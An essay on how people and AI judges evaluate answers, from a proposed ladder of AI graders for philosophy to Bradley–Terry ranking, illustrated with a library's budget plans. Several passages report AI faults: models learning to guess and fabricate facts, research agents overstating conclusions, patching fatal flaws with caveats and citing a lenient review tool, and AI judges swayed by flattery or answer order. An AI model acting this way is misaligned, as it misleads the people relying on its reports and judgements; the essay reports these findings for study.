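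People also miss errors that they could easily find. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although a simple sum would show that this makes the total $1.20. About half of students at top American universities gave this kind of intuitive wrong answer, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective ones.

### The ladder

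Bentham's Bulldog's plan for building AI systems that are better at philosophy than any human relies on the claim that philosophers can recognise work above their own level. Philosophers first grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers modify the systems to do better. If philosophers can recognise such work, this should produce systems somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own conclusions, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion would count as evidence of bad reasoning.

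The main objection is that recognition may fail at some level. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen but replies that the pattern seems to hold in philosophy and elsewhere, so an abrupt stop would be a bit surprising. A second objection is that skill may not lead to truth. The ideal Kantian might be exactly as skilled as the ideal utilitarian, in which case better philosophers would never converge. Bentham's Bulldog answers that someone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that some level of competence in philosophy may likewise let a person see which moral theory is true.

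The reply to the first objection is inadequate, because graders' ability to recognise better systems could decline gradually and still ruin the plan. Suppose the graders at each level have a 90 per cent chance of choosing a system that is better over one that only seems better. The chance that they choose correctly at five levels in a row is about 59 per cent. A mistake also does more harm here than in ordinary marking, because the wrongly chosen system becomes the next grader. The comparison with biology is not reassuring either, because biologists could use fossils and breeding experiments to correct their mistakes, while the ladder has only the graders.

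Using AI systems as graders raises a further problem. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* points out that training a model against an AI judge of philosophical quality pulls the model towards what the judge already believes. Telling the judge to reward only skill may not prevent this, since graders tend to find arguments for their own views more skilful. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several systems and trusting them where they converge. Convergence would be good evidence if the systems had reached their views independently, but weak evidence if they resemble Goldman's guru and followers.

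### Shulman's proposal

The essay also reports a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that doesn't require anyone to recognise good philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different approach to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another might prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data closely. The developers would test them on checkable questions in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to the ones that did best. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan.

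One objection is that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about questions that can't be checked. Success in science might depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting from the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts this possibility, but replies that the plan comes about as close to assurance as we can get. If systems that reason superbly everywhere else cannot do philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of the answers. These systems might also lack common human biases, such as neglecting numbers too large to picture.

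A comment on Forethought's site disputes this reply, arguing that if the two kinds of question differ, people can think carefully about how and adjust for it. They can also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in their own right. Another comment, which seems to be the author's response, suggests adding test cases from philosophy where people are already confident of the answer. This would catch some bad systems, but it would also bring back the human judgement that the plan was supposed to replace.

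Kahneman and Klein's work on professionals gives another reason for doubt, since skill at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one. Training on checkable questions might even make a model worse at philosophy. According to Inspecting Intelligence, such training usually gives a model the same reward for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so the model learns to guess. An older OpenAI model, o3, made up answers to 33 per cent of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for its predecessor. Guessing would be a serious fault in philosophy, where the best response is often that nobody knows or that the question is confused. The post presents the harm to philosophical ability as a hypothesis, and its author knows of no test for it.

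Shulman's proposal still has a sensible everyday version. The librarian could prefer an adviser whose way of thinking has worked on library questions later settled by door counts. This extends Goldman's use of track records from checkable questions to a similar uncheckable one, and it becomes less reliable as the questions become less similar.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

Readers also need to decide what to read, and some use authorship as a guide. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explained why he does not want AI-written emails about philosophy and argued that journals should reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. A paper offers evidence for a view, but readers with limited time also need evidence about how good that evidence is. Schwitzgebel says expert authorship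 provides this second kind of evidence, even if an AI system had produced an identical text.

He gives two reasons not to treat an expert's approval of an AI draft as equivalent to writing it. People easily accept an approximate word when reading a finished sentence, but would have searched for a better one if they were writing it. Experts' word choices also reflect distinctions they may not know they are making, so they cannot check whether a draft makes those distinctions. He does not call for philosophers to stop using AI systems altogether.

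In the replies on Daily Nous, Dale E. Miller agrees that human authorship is useful evidence about a random paper on the internet. But he thinks publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence that authorship hardly matters. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician answers that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have.

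Miller's reply seems to depend on how good the submissions are. Suppose that 30 per cent of papers by experts are worth reading but only 1 per cent of AI-written ones are, and that referees accept 60 per cent of the worthwhile papers and 5 per cent of the others. An accepted paper then has an 84 per cent chance of being worth reading if an expert wrote it, but only an 11 per cent chance if an AI did. Imperfect refereeing therefore does not remove a large difference in the quality of submissions.

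The 1 per cent figure is plausible. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran recounts talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. This account is second-hand and concerns mathematics. Referees would also see a much better selection if someone read all 1,000 papers and submitted only the best ten. As AI systems improve, the difference in the calculation should shrink or even reverse. Schwitzgebel's premise that human experts think better than AI systems is about present systems, so readers would have to keep checking it.

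Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objects to requiring human authorship, because nobody can publicly verify it. Editors would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust and damage anonymous review. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, shared an online test that asks people to pick out AI-written hotel reviews. His colleagues scored between 53 and 66 per cent, barely better than guessing at the lower end. Hotel reviews are short and formulaic, as a critic in the discussion pointed out, so people may do better with a philosophy paper.

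Braham also doubts that human judgement deserves its privileged position. He had Anthropic's Claude grade short exam answers from 49 students and compared the results with his own marking. He found that he had been lenient with neat handwriting and harsh with scrawls, and that he had marked in generous and severe streaks as he got tired. He thinks a convincing account of consciousness from an AI system would deserve readers, just as mathematicians set to work on an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Patrick Lin, who avoids AI-assisted writing partly to keep his reading manageable, answers that philosophy rarely has such clear, verifiable results. Braham replies that some philosophy does, such as a proof that two principles are equivalent or that a position collapses into the one it was meant to replace.

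Readers who know who wrote a text, and little else about it, can therefore reasonably use authorship to decide what to read first. Authorship becomes less useful once they have read the text closely. It makes no difference who wrote Answer B if the librarian has already found that it cannot explain the loans figure.

### Turning expert judgement into an AI judge

There are too few experts to read everything, so some developers try to build experts' standards into an AI judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI answers about the news. Several of the researchers work at Forum AI, the company that builds it. The team interviewed senior practitioners about specific AI answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of examples, and the developers adjusted the AI judge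 until it reproduced those labels.

The first test was whether experts agreed. Two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83. Alpha was 0.69 for whether a source was state-controlled, 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 for which way the non-neutral answers leaned. The team had set a minimum of 0.67, below the 0.8 that Krippendorff usually advises.

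The second test used F1 to compare the AI judge's labels with those the experts had agreed on. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. The AI judge scored 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own standards for source quality, giving them examples but no expert labels. On a chance-corrected measure of agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 and the two agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison is a little unfair because the experts had decided what counted as a bad source, including anything state-controlled, and nobody had told the agents. The result shows that a capable model cannot guess a panel's definitions, but it doesn't show that the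 definitions are right. Even the expert-guided judge agreed only modestly with the experts about the sourcing of whole answers (correlation 0.37).

These results mostly concern reliability. The study acknowledges that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might have set different standards. It cites Kahneman and Klein to justify relying on experts, and lists intelligence analysis among the fields that arguably meet the two conditions. But Kahneman and Klein cite a review that places intelligence analysts among the professions where experienced people perform poorly. Experts can recognise a scholarly journal by regular cues, but judging political neutrality is harder to learn from experience because no later event shows that a verdict was wrong.

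### Experts who know the question

Another study used experts who had worked on the exact question they were judging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given unexpected kinds of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded by Anthropic, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a publishable paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

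Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed that the agents had reviewed the literature and run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. But they found the choice of data poorly justified, the writing almost impossible to follow and the conclusions too strong. One agent had tried a few signals that might detect unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal could work.

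The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and were coauthors of the study. Any of these could have made them harsher. Any bias towards their own approach was probably limited, since both said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them whatever the reviewers thought. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and they cannot show what newer systems can do.

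Ordinary peer review would have been blind but less informed. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The original authors, by contrast, had spent months on the question, which gave them some of the practice that Kahneman and Klein require.

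The study also included AI reviewers, which the agents consulted as they worked. The AI reviewers' final reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, including the objection that a few failed signals prove very little. But they listed the fatal problems beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to. One outside review tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

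The AI reviewers identified faults that the agents could not repair, so AI seems better at recognising good work than at producing it, as the ladder requires. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about that conclusion because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

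## How comparing answers in pairs produces a ranking

Comparative judgement means deciding which of two answers is better instead of scoring each alone. If a reviewer is so severe that they reject every paper, the rejections don't help an editor decide which papers to prefer. But if the editor asked that reviewer which of two papers is better, the reviewer's harshness would apply to both, so the reply could still be useful. With enough such decisions, a simple statistical model can put a whole set of answers in order.

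### Why "which is better?" is often the easier question

The librarian can prefer Answer A to Answer B just by noticing that A fits the loans figure and B doesn't. Giving A seven out of ten requires a stable idea of what a seven is, which the librarian has to apply the same way from one day to the next.

People can judge answers more accurately when they compare them. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) reports an experiment in which paid online workers judged students' short answers. The workers were right 73 per cent of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86 per cent of the time when they compared the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had worked out the correct verdicts themselves, which nobody can do for the library.

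*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) covers a more subjective task, judging how well a caption fits a picture. To test scoring against direct comparison fairly, the researchers converted each rater's scores into the comparisons they implied. Raters still agreed more when they compared directly, and they worked faster.

### From a preference to a probability

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the mathematics in 1927. It follows from the scoring model used earlier, in which a score is the sum of quality, severity, bias and noise. Leaving bias aside for a moment, one evaluator who reads A and B forms two impressions:

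xA = qA + s + eA

xB = qB + s + eB

The evaluator prefers A if xA is larger than xB. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

xA − xB = (qA − qB) + (eA − eB)

The severity *s* has disappeared, because the same person read both answers. What remains is the true difference in quality plus the difference between two pieces of noise. Thurstone's simplest version, known as Case V, assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, has the same standard deviation σ for every answer, and is independent from one answer to the next. The variances of the two pieces of noise add up to 2σ², so their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that the evaluator prefers A is therefore

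P(A preferred to B) = Φ((qA − qB) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the answers are equally good, z is 0 and the chance is 50 per cent.

Suppose A is better by half a point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. Then z is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35, and A wins 64 per cent of the time. If instead one evaluator scores A and another scores B, and severity also varies between evaluators with a standard deviation of one point, the total variance is 4 instead of 2. So z falls to 0.5/2, or 0.25, and A gets the higher score only 60 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation of severity were two points, that figure would be 56 per cent, while a single evaluator comparing both answers would still be right 64 per cent of the time.

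Four percentage points is a modest gain, and having one person score both answers would achieve it too, as long as that person's severity stayed the same. Matthew Braham's did not, since he had generous and severe streaks. Repeating the comparison with more people helps more. If five evaluators independently compare the same two answers and the majority decides, the better one wins about 75 per cent of the time.

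Bias does not cancel when two answers are compared directly, because it differs between them. In the earlier table of marks, bias favoured Answer B over Answer A by about seven points in total, more than A's true lead of four. The five evaluators in that table would also choose B in a direct comparison, and they would almost always agree with each other.

Most people now use a version of the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a strength, θ, and replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape but is easier to calculate with:

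P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

A gap of 0 in strength gives a 50 per cent chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale.

### Ranking four library answers

Suppose the librarian gets a fourth proposal, Answer D, to spend the £40,000 on new books. Ten evaluators who have studied the visits and loans figures each compare all six possible pairs. The table shows how often each answer beat each of the others, with the answers in order of strength.

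| Answer | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Total wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reopen in the evenings | – | 8 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 1.92 |
| C: ask the lapsed visitors | 4 | 7 | – | 8 | 19 | 1.42 |
| B: events and a campaign | 2 | – | 3 | 6 | 11 | 0.50 |
| D: buy new books | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 7 | 0 |

A computer finds the strengths by first setting them all equal, which predicts 15 wins for each answer. It then raises A's strength, because A won more than 15, and lowers D's, because D won fewer. It repeats these adjustments until the predicted totals match the real ones. With the strengths in the table, A should beat C 6.2 times in ten, B 8.1 times and D 8.7 times, which adds up to its 23 wins. Only the gaps between strengths affect the predictions, so D is set at zero for convenience.

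The order of A and C is very uncertain, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split of 6–4 or wider about three times in four. The evidence that both are better than D is much stronger.

Here, counting wins would produce the same order, because every answer faced the same opponents equally often. The model becomes useful when that isn't so. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, more than anyone will compare, so some answers will face stronger opponents than others. In the model, a win over a strong answer counts for more than a win over a weak one. The model can also estimate the result of a comparison that never took place.

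The method assumes that the evaluators roughly share one idea of quality. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of programming hints written by people and by AI systems, describes a shared underlying ranking as a core assumption. The councillor who thinks the library exists to get children reading might choose D every time, for a good reason. The model would treat those votes as noise, and the ranking would not show that the evaluators disagreed about what the library is for.

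### What exam markers have found

Education researchers have tested comparative judgement mostly on students' work. Teachers or examiners read two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. The usual measure of reliability is scale separation reliability, which is the share of the variation in the scores that is not due to estimation error:

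reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) ÷ variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 1, the reliability is 0.75. Another measure, split-halves reliability, is found by dividing the judges into two groups and checking how well their separate rankings match. Both measures are widely used, according to *Comparative judgement as a research tool* by Kinnear, Jones and Davies.

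Reported reliabilities are often high. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays, with a reliability of 0.97. In *Howzat?*, the reliabilities for four sets of programming hints ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. The judges in that study decided so quickly that they probably didn't read most of the hints in full, so a respectable reliability doesn't guarantee careful reading.

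Estimates of how many comparisons are needed vary widely, partly because researchers aim for different levels of reliability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets that found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a post by RM Compare, which sells comparative judgement software, gives the older guidance as 26 to 37 comparisons per item for a reliability near 0.90. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* recommends 41, based on simulations. Each comparison involves two items, so 100 items need 500 comparisons at ten per item and 2,050 at 41.

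*Comparative judgement in education research* explains that comparisons are more reliable when the work is more varied. High reliability for a mixed pile of school essays is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators could separate four competent plans for a library.

Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, raised a more serious problem in 2015. Many systems save effort by pairing adaptively, matching essays with similar scores so far. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes his simulations, which showed that adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability.

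In an extreme case, judges might compare 64 essays by tossing a coin each time. In each round, the system pairs essays with the same number of wins. After six rounds, exactly one essay has won every time, and its last win was over an essay that had won five in a row. The model gives it a very high score for beating an opponent with such a strong record, although all of those wins were luck. Likewise, the essay that lost every time gets a very low score. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula treats much of that spread as real differences in quality. With random pairing, a lucky essay would mostly have beaten average ones, so the model would give it a lower score.

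Supporters of the method have largely accepted the point. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* agrees that the adaptive part of the algorithm had a problem, and treats it as the kind of flaw to expect in any new invention. The 0.97 for the geography essays came from adaptive pairing, so it may be too high. The measure otherwise seems sound. In an analysis of 26 assessments that *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* also cites, it closely matched the agreement between separate halves of the judging panels. But it can also be too high when judges have different ideas of quality, as they probably would for the library.

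There is less evidence on validity. When a chemistry teacher in Ireland used comparative judgement to assess students' understanding of an experiment, the results correlated with test marks as expected. Comparison seemed to reward scientific understanding, while marking rewarded factual recall. Comparison also took notably longer than marking.

### Scoring and pairing with AI judges

AI judges also often do better when they see two answers together, but this is at best indirect evidence about people.

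*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 654 pairs of web pages that experts had already compared. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each page separately, its scores matched the experts' preferences in 61 per cent of cases. When it scored both pages together, they matched in 70 per cent, the highest of any model but below the 85 per cent that human judges reached. Across all the models, seeing both pages together raised agreement by more than eight percentage points on average. Separate scoring improved when the models used a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead of a five-point scale, which suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding what each point on a scale means.

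The gains were larger in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how natural AI answers sound in 47 varieties of language. Whether the models saw one answer or both, they marked each from one to five, and the researchers inferred preferences from the marks. Seeing both answers raised agreement with human preferences by 10 to 18 percentage points, including a rise from 42 to 59 per cent for GPT-4.1. Giving a model three marked examples barely helped, so seeing the competing answer seems to have been more useful than a general sense of the scale. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because separate marks on a five-point scale must often tie by chance.

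*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two AI judges agreed on whether AI replies to people's personal problems took the same approach as a human reply, such as comforting or challenging the person. When the judges rated the replies separately, their preferences correlated at 0.36, and they agreed on the better of two replies 75 per cent of the time. When they compared each reply directly with the human one, the figures rose to 0.71 and 88 per cent. Direct comparison clearly made the judgements more reliable, though not necessarily more valid.

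Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, explains why adding more test questions can't always rescue separate scores. An AI judge may have a particular liking for one system's answers that goes beyond its general severity. More questions average out the noise but leave that liking untouched, so the reliability of a single judge approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance of judges' particular likings)

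With current judges, Anand found ceilings between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. When the judges instead chose between each system's answer and a fixed rival's, the ceiling was 0.986, though this figure is imprecise because the test covered only 11 systems. The judges' individual preferences seem to matter less when they only have to choose a winner. Removing differences in how harshly judges score cannot explain the improvement, because the same judges had already scored every system.

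Other evidence favours scoring answers separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers for which an AI judge already had a preference and rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. When they asked again, the preference changed in about 35 per cent of cases if the judge compared the two answers directly, but in only 9 per cent if it scored each one separately.

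In another test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed their formatting instructions, and both answers in every pair followed them perfectly. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent when comparing them directly. The judges were open-weight models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact rates may be different now.

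The subtraction in Thurstone's model helps to explain the result, because it removes whatever two answers have in common. If the answers are equally good, a judge who must choose between them will choose based on noise or bias. When one answer is much better, the same bias matters less. Pairing therefore works best when the answers differ in quality but are similar in style. This is a reason to remove headings and bold type before evaluators compare answers, as *SciArena* did.

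### When seeing both answers reverses the preference

People's preferences can also reverse when they see two options together. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one would pay $24 on average for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both would pay $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one.

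Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously a defect. The number of entries becomes easier to judge when people see a dictionary with 10,000 beside one with 20,000.

Answer B's polish, like the intact cover, is obvious at once. Whether an answer explains the loans figure is more like the number of entries. Someone who reads only B may not realise that an answer could explain why loans held up, but they are much more likely to notice that B doesn't after also reading A.

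But joint viewing isn't always the better guide. The town will live with only one plan, and a difference that stands out on paper may be imperceptible in practice. If one plan is expected to bring 21,000 extra visits and another 22,000, the larger number looks like a reason to choose the second, though no one in the library would notice the difference. They might well notice that the second plan closes the children's room on Saturdays.

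### How comparison misleads

A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the AI judges saw its answer first. The typical improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons was 7 points, so order alone could produce a difference of that size. Only about 16 per cent of the studies in Anand's audit controlled for order.

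Models differ in which position they favour. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the web pages, GPT-4.1's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the second page. DeepSeek-V3's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first page when it judged without set criteria, but slightly favoured the second when it scored both pages on a list of criteria. Both models had instructions to ignore the order. It is safer to show a model every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. A person who has already read both answers can't judge them afresh, so the librarian would do better to give half the evaluators one order and half the other.

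Contrast effects make an answer seem better or worse depending on what the reader has just read. In a 1982 experiment on essay marking, John Daly and Fran Dickson-Markman found that readers gave the same middling essay lower marks after a run of strong essays than after a run of weak ones. Contrast therefore affects separate scoring as well as comparison. In a comparison, it is more likely to exaggerate the winner's quality than to change which answer wins. A councillor who reads Answer C straight after a proposal to repaint the front door may support Answer C more strongly than it deserves.

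A third option can also change the choice between the other two. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered 100 students subscriptions to *The Economist*. When the choice was between online access for $59 and online access plus the printed magazine for $125, 68 chose online access alone and 32 chose the combined subscription. Ariely then added a third offer, the printed magazine alone for $125. Nobody chose it, but 84 students now took the combined subscription and only 16 took online access. The third offer acted as a decoy, making the combined subscription look like a bargain.

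A decoy for Answer B would be the same events programme at the same price without the social-media campaign. Nobody would choose it, but beside it B would seem to include the campaign for free. This should not happen in the Bradley–Terry model, because the odds between two answers depend only on their own strengths. It is less clear how often decoys matter outside such demonstrations. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the effect often vanished when people saw pictures or descriptions instead of numbers. Pairs have an advantage over longer lists because they don't show a decoy alongside the two answers being compared. Tripathi and colleagues mention that AI judges are similarly sensitive to the set of options when they rank several answers at once.

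*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research which found that comparing answers made both people and models more prone to favour superficial traits such as length and tone. The paper also notes that separate scoring is easier to fool with text designed to trick the judge, so neither method is safe against every kind of manipulation. Anyone comparing Answer A's plain paragraphs with Answer B will notice B's headings first, which is another reason to write down the requirements beforehand.

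Pairs of answers that are close in quality cause most of the inconsistency. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare evenly matched answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that pair. The models were choosing between answers they rated almost equally, since the average gap was less than half a point out of ten when they scored the answers separately.

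This matters less for a long ranking than it might seem. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) point out that when two answers have nearly the same strength, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each has a nearly even chance of winning. They asked AI judges which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times in 66 per cent of cases for the closest quarter of pairs, and in 96 per cent for the quarter that were furthest apart.

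A much weaker model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict in only 22 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their overall rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. The weaker model was inconsistent on similar texts but still distinguished easy texts from hard ones. This is less reassuring for the librarian, who is choosing between A and C, one of the two closest pairs in the table. If the comparisons cannot separate them, it would be more honest to call it a tie and decide on another basis, such as which plan is easier to reverse.

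A win also counts the same whether it is narrow or overwhelming. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared rankings based on overall scores with those based on pairs, using automatic measures instead of judges. Overall scores gave more reliable rankings, and pairwise rankings worked poorly when ties were common. When the researchers added long strings of random text to 5 per cent of the outputs, two of the three overall scores fell sharply but the pairwise ranking barely changed. Ranking by wins is acceptable if occasional failures do little harm, but it would put an adviser first whose plans are usually slightly better than a rival's, even if they sometimes bankrupt the library.

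### What the strengths cannot say

Both models use only the difference between two answers. If every answer became six points worse, the difference would stay the same:

(qA − 6) − (qB − 6) = qA − qB

The probabilities, expected numbers of wins and fitted strengths would all be unchanged. Answer A ranks above the other three with 1.92, but it would have the same number even if all four plans were a waste of £40,000. More comparisons among the same four answers would make the ranking more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the best answer is good enough to choose.

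## Why an answer should be tested against genuine alternatives

Ranking the librarian's four plans cannot show whether the best of them is worth £40,000, but comparing them with a plan from elsewhere might. Suppose the head of a library in a neighbouring town answers the same question without seeing the other plans. Her plan, Answer E, is to open late on two evenings a week. She expects about 6,000 extra visits a year and would stop after six months if there had been fewer than 1,500. Answer A had looked complete, but comparing it with Answer E shows that it lacks an estimate of how many people would return and a point at which to give up.

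### What a rival answer adds

Rereading an answer is a decent way to find contradictions and unsupported claims, because they are on the page, but a poor way to find omissions. The librarian could read Answer A five times without noticing that it lacks a stopping point, because nothing in the text shows that one is missing.

A rival answer can also expose an assumption. Answer A depends on people who stopped coming returning if the doors were open, but some may have found another place to work or bought a computer. Answer C doesn't depend on this assumption, because it proposes asking them. A reader who shares the assumption is unlikely to notice it until they see an answer that works without it.

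Sometimes a rival answer rests on a different reading of the question. Answers A and B treat "What should we do first?" as a question about what to buy, while answer C treats it as one about what to find out before buying anything. Both readings are reasonable, but the librarian can't choose between them without knowing that there are two.

Finally, a better alternative can raise the standard for judging an answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which Anthropic's Fable 5 designed a ring that was clearly better than earlier AI systems' designs but not as good as a human's. Someone who had seen only the AI designs might have thought it excellent.

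### How evidence separates two answers

A fact supports one answer over another only if it is more likely when the first is right. For two rival answers, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is right ÷ chance of the evidence if B is right)

For a plan, "right" has to refer to the explanation behind it. Answer A's explanation is that the shorter hours drove visitors away, and Answer B's is that residents no longer know what the library offers. Suppose the librarian starts out thinking these equally likely and then looks at the visitor figures. If A's explanation is right, figures like these are 80 per cent likely. Whether they support A depends on how likely they are under B's explanation. If they are also 80 per cent likely under B's, the ratio is 1, the odds stay even, and the figures favour neither answer. If they are only 20 per cent likely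 under B's, the ratio is 4 and the even odds become four to one, which makes A's explanation 80 per cent likely.

The figures fit Answer A equally well in both cases, so the librarian could never tell which case is real by studying A more closely. The difference lies in what B's explanation predicts. Evidence that fits A poorly can even support it strongly, if it fits B much worse. For example, evidence that is 10 per cent likely under A but 1 per cent likely under B would raise the probability of A from 50 to 91 per cent.

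The same reasoning helps in choosing what to check. The hourly door-counter records are useful because the two explanations imply different times for the missing visits. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe the physicist John Platt's version of this method, "strong inference", in which a scientist first thinks of plausible alternatives and then looks for data that would distinguish them. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues add that observers have long urged people to consider alternatives, apparently with little effect.

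The percentages in such a calculation are themselves judgements, and a librarian who likes Answer A can choose ones that favour it. Writing them down still helps, because it shows people where they disagree. Two councillors might find, for example, that they differ only on how likely the loans figure would be under B's explanation.

### What makes an alternative genuine

A second answer provides this kind of test only if it is a genuine alternative, which means that it meets four conditions:

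- It is competent, so an informed person could sensibly recommend it.
- It differs in substance. It leads to a different action or relies on a different explanation, so there is something the librarian could find out that would favour one answer over the other.
- Its author produced it independently, without seeing the answer under judgement or copying from the same source.
- The evaluator takes it seriously enough that it could win.

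Two common substitutes for a genuine alternative fail to test an answer. One is a paraphrase. For example, a chatbot's second reply might recommend that the library "restore its weekday evening service, whose withdrawal preceded the decline", which is Answer A in other words. The other is a straw man, a weak option that an author includes because it is easy to defeat. For example, Answer A might end by suggesting that the library could repaint the front door instead.

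| Condition | Answer A reworded | Repainting the front door | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different in substance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | No | No, A's author chose it | Yes |
| Taken seriously | Perhaps | No | Yes, if the librarian is willing to choose it |

Neither a paraphrase nor a straw man is much use as an alternative. Any fact is equally likely under an answer and its paraphrase, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no evidence can favour one over the other. A paraphrase may even do harm if the librarian mistakes it for a second opinion. A straw man is easy to rule out, but doing so adds little support for the answer because hardly anyone believed the straw man. If the librarian gives A's explanation 50 per cent, B's 49 per cent and the shabby front door 1 per cent, ruling out the front door as the explanation raises A's only to 50.5 per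 cent.

Answers A and E both extend the evening hours, but they still differ in substance, because a record of which evenings used to be busy could support one over the other. Both rely on the same explanation, though, so the librarian needs B or C to test it.

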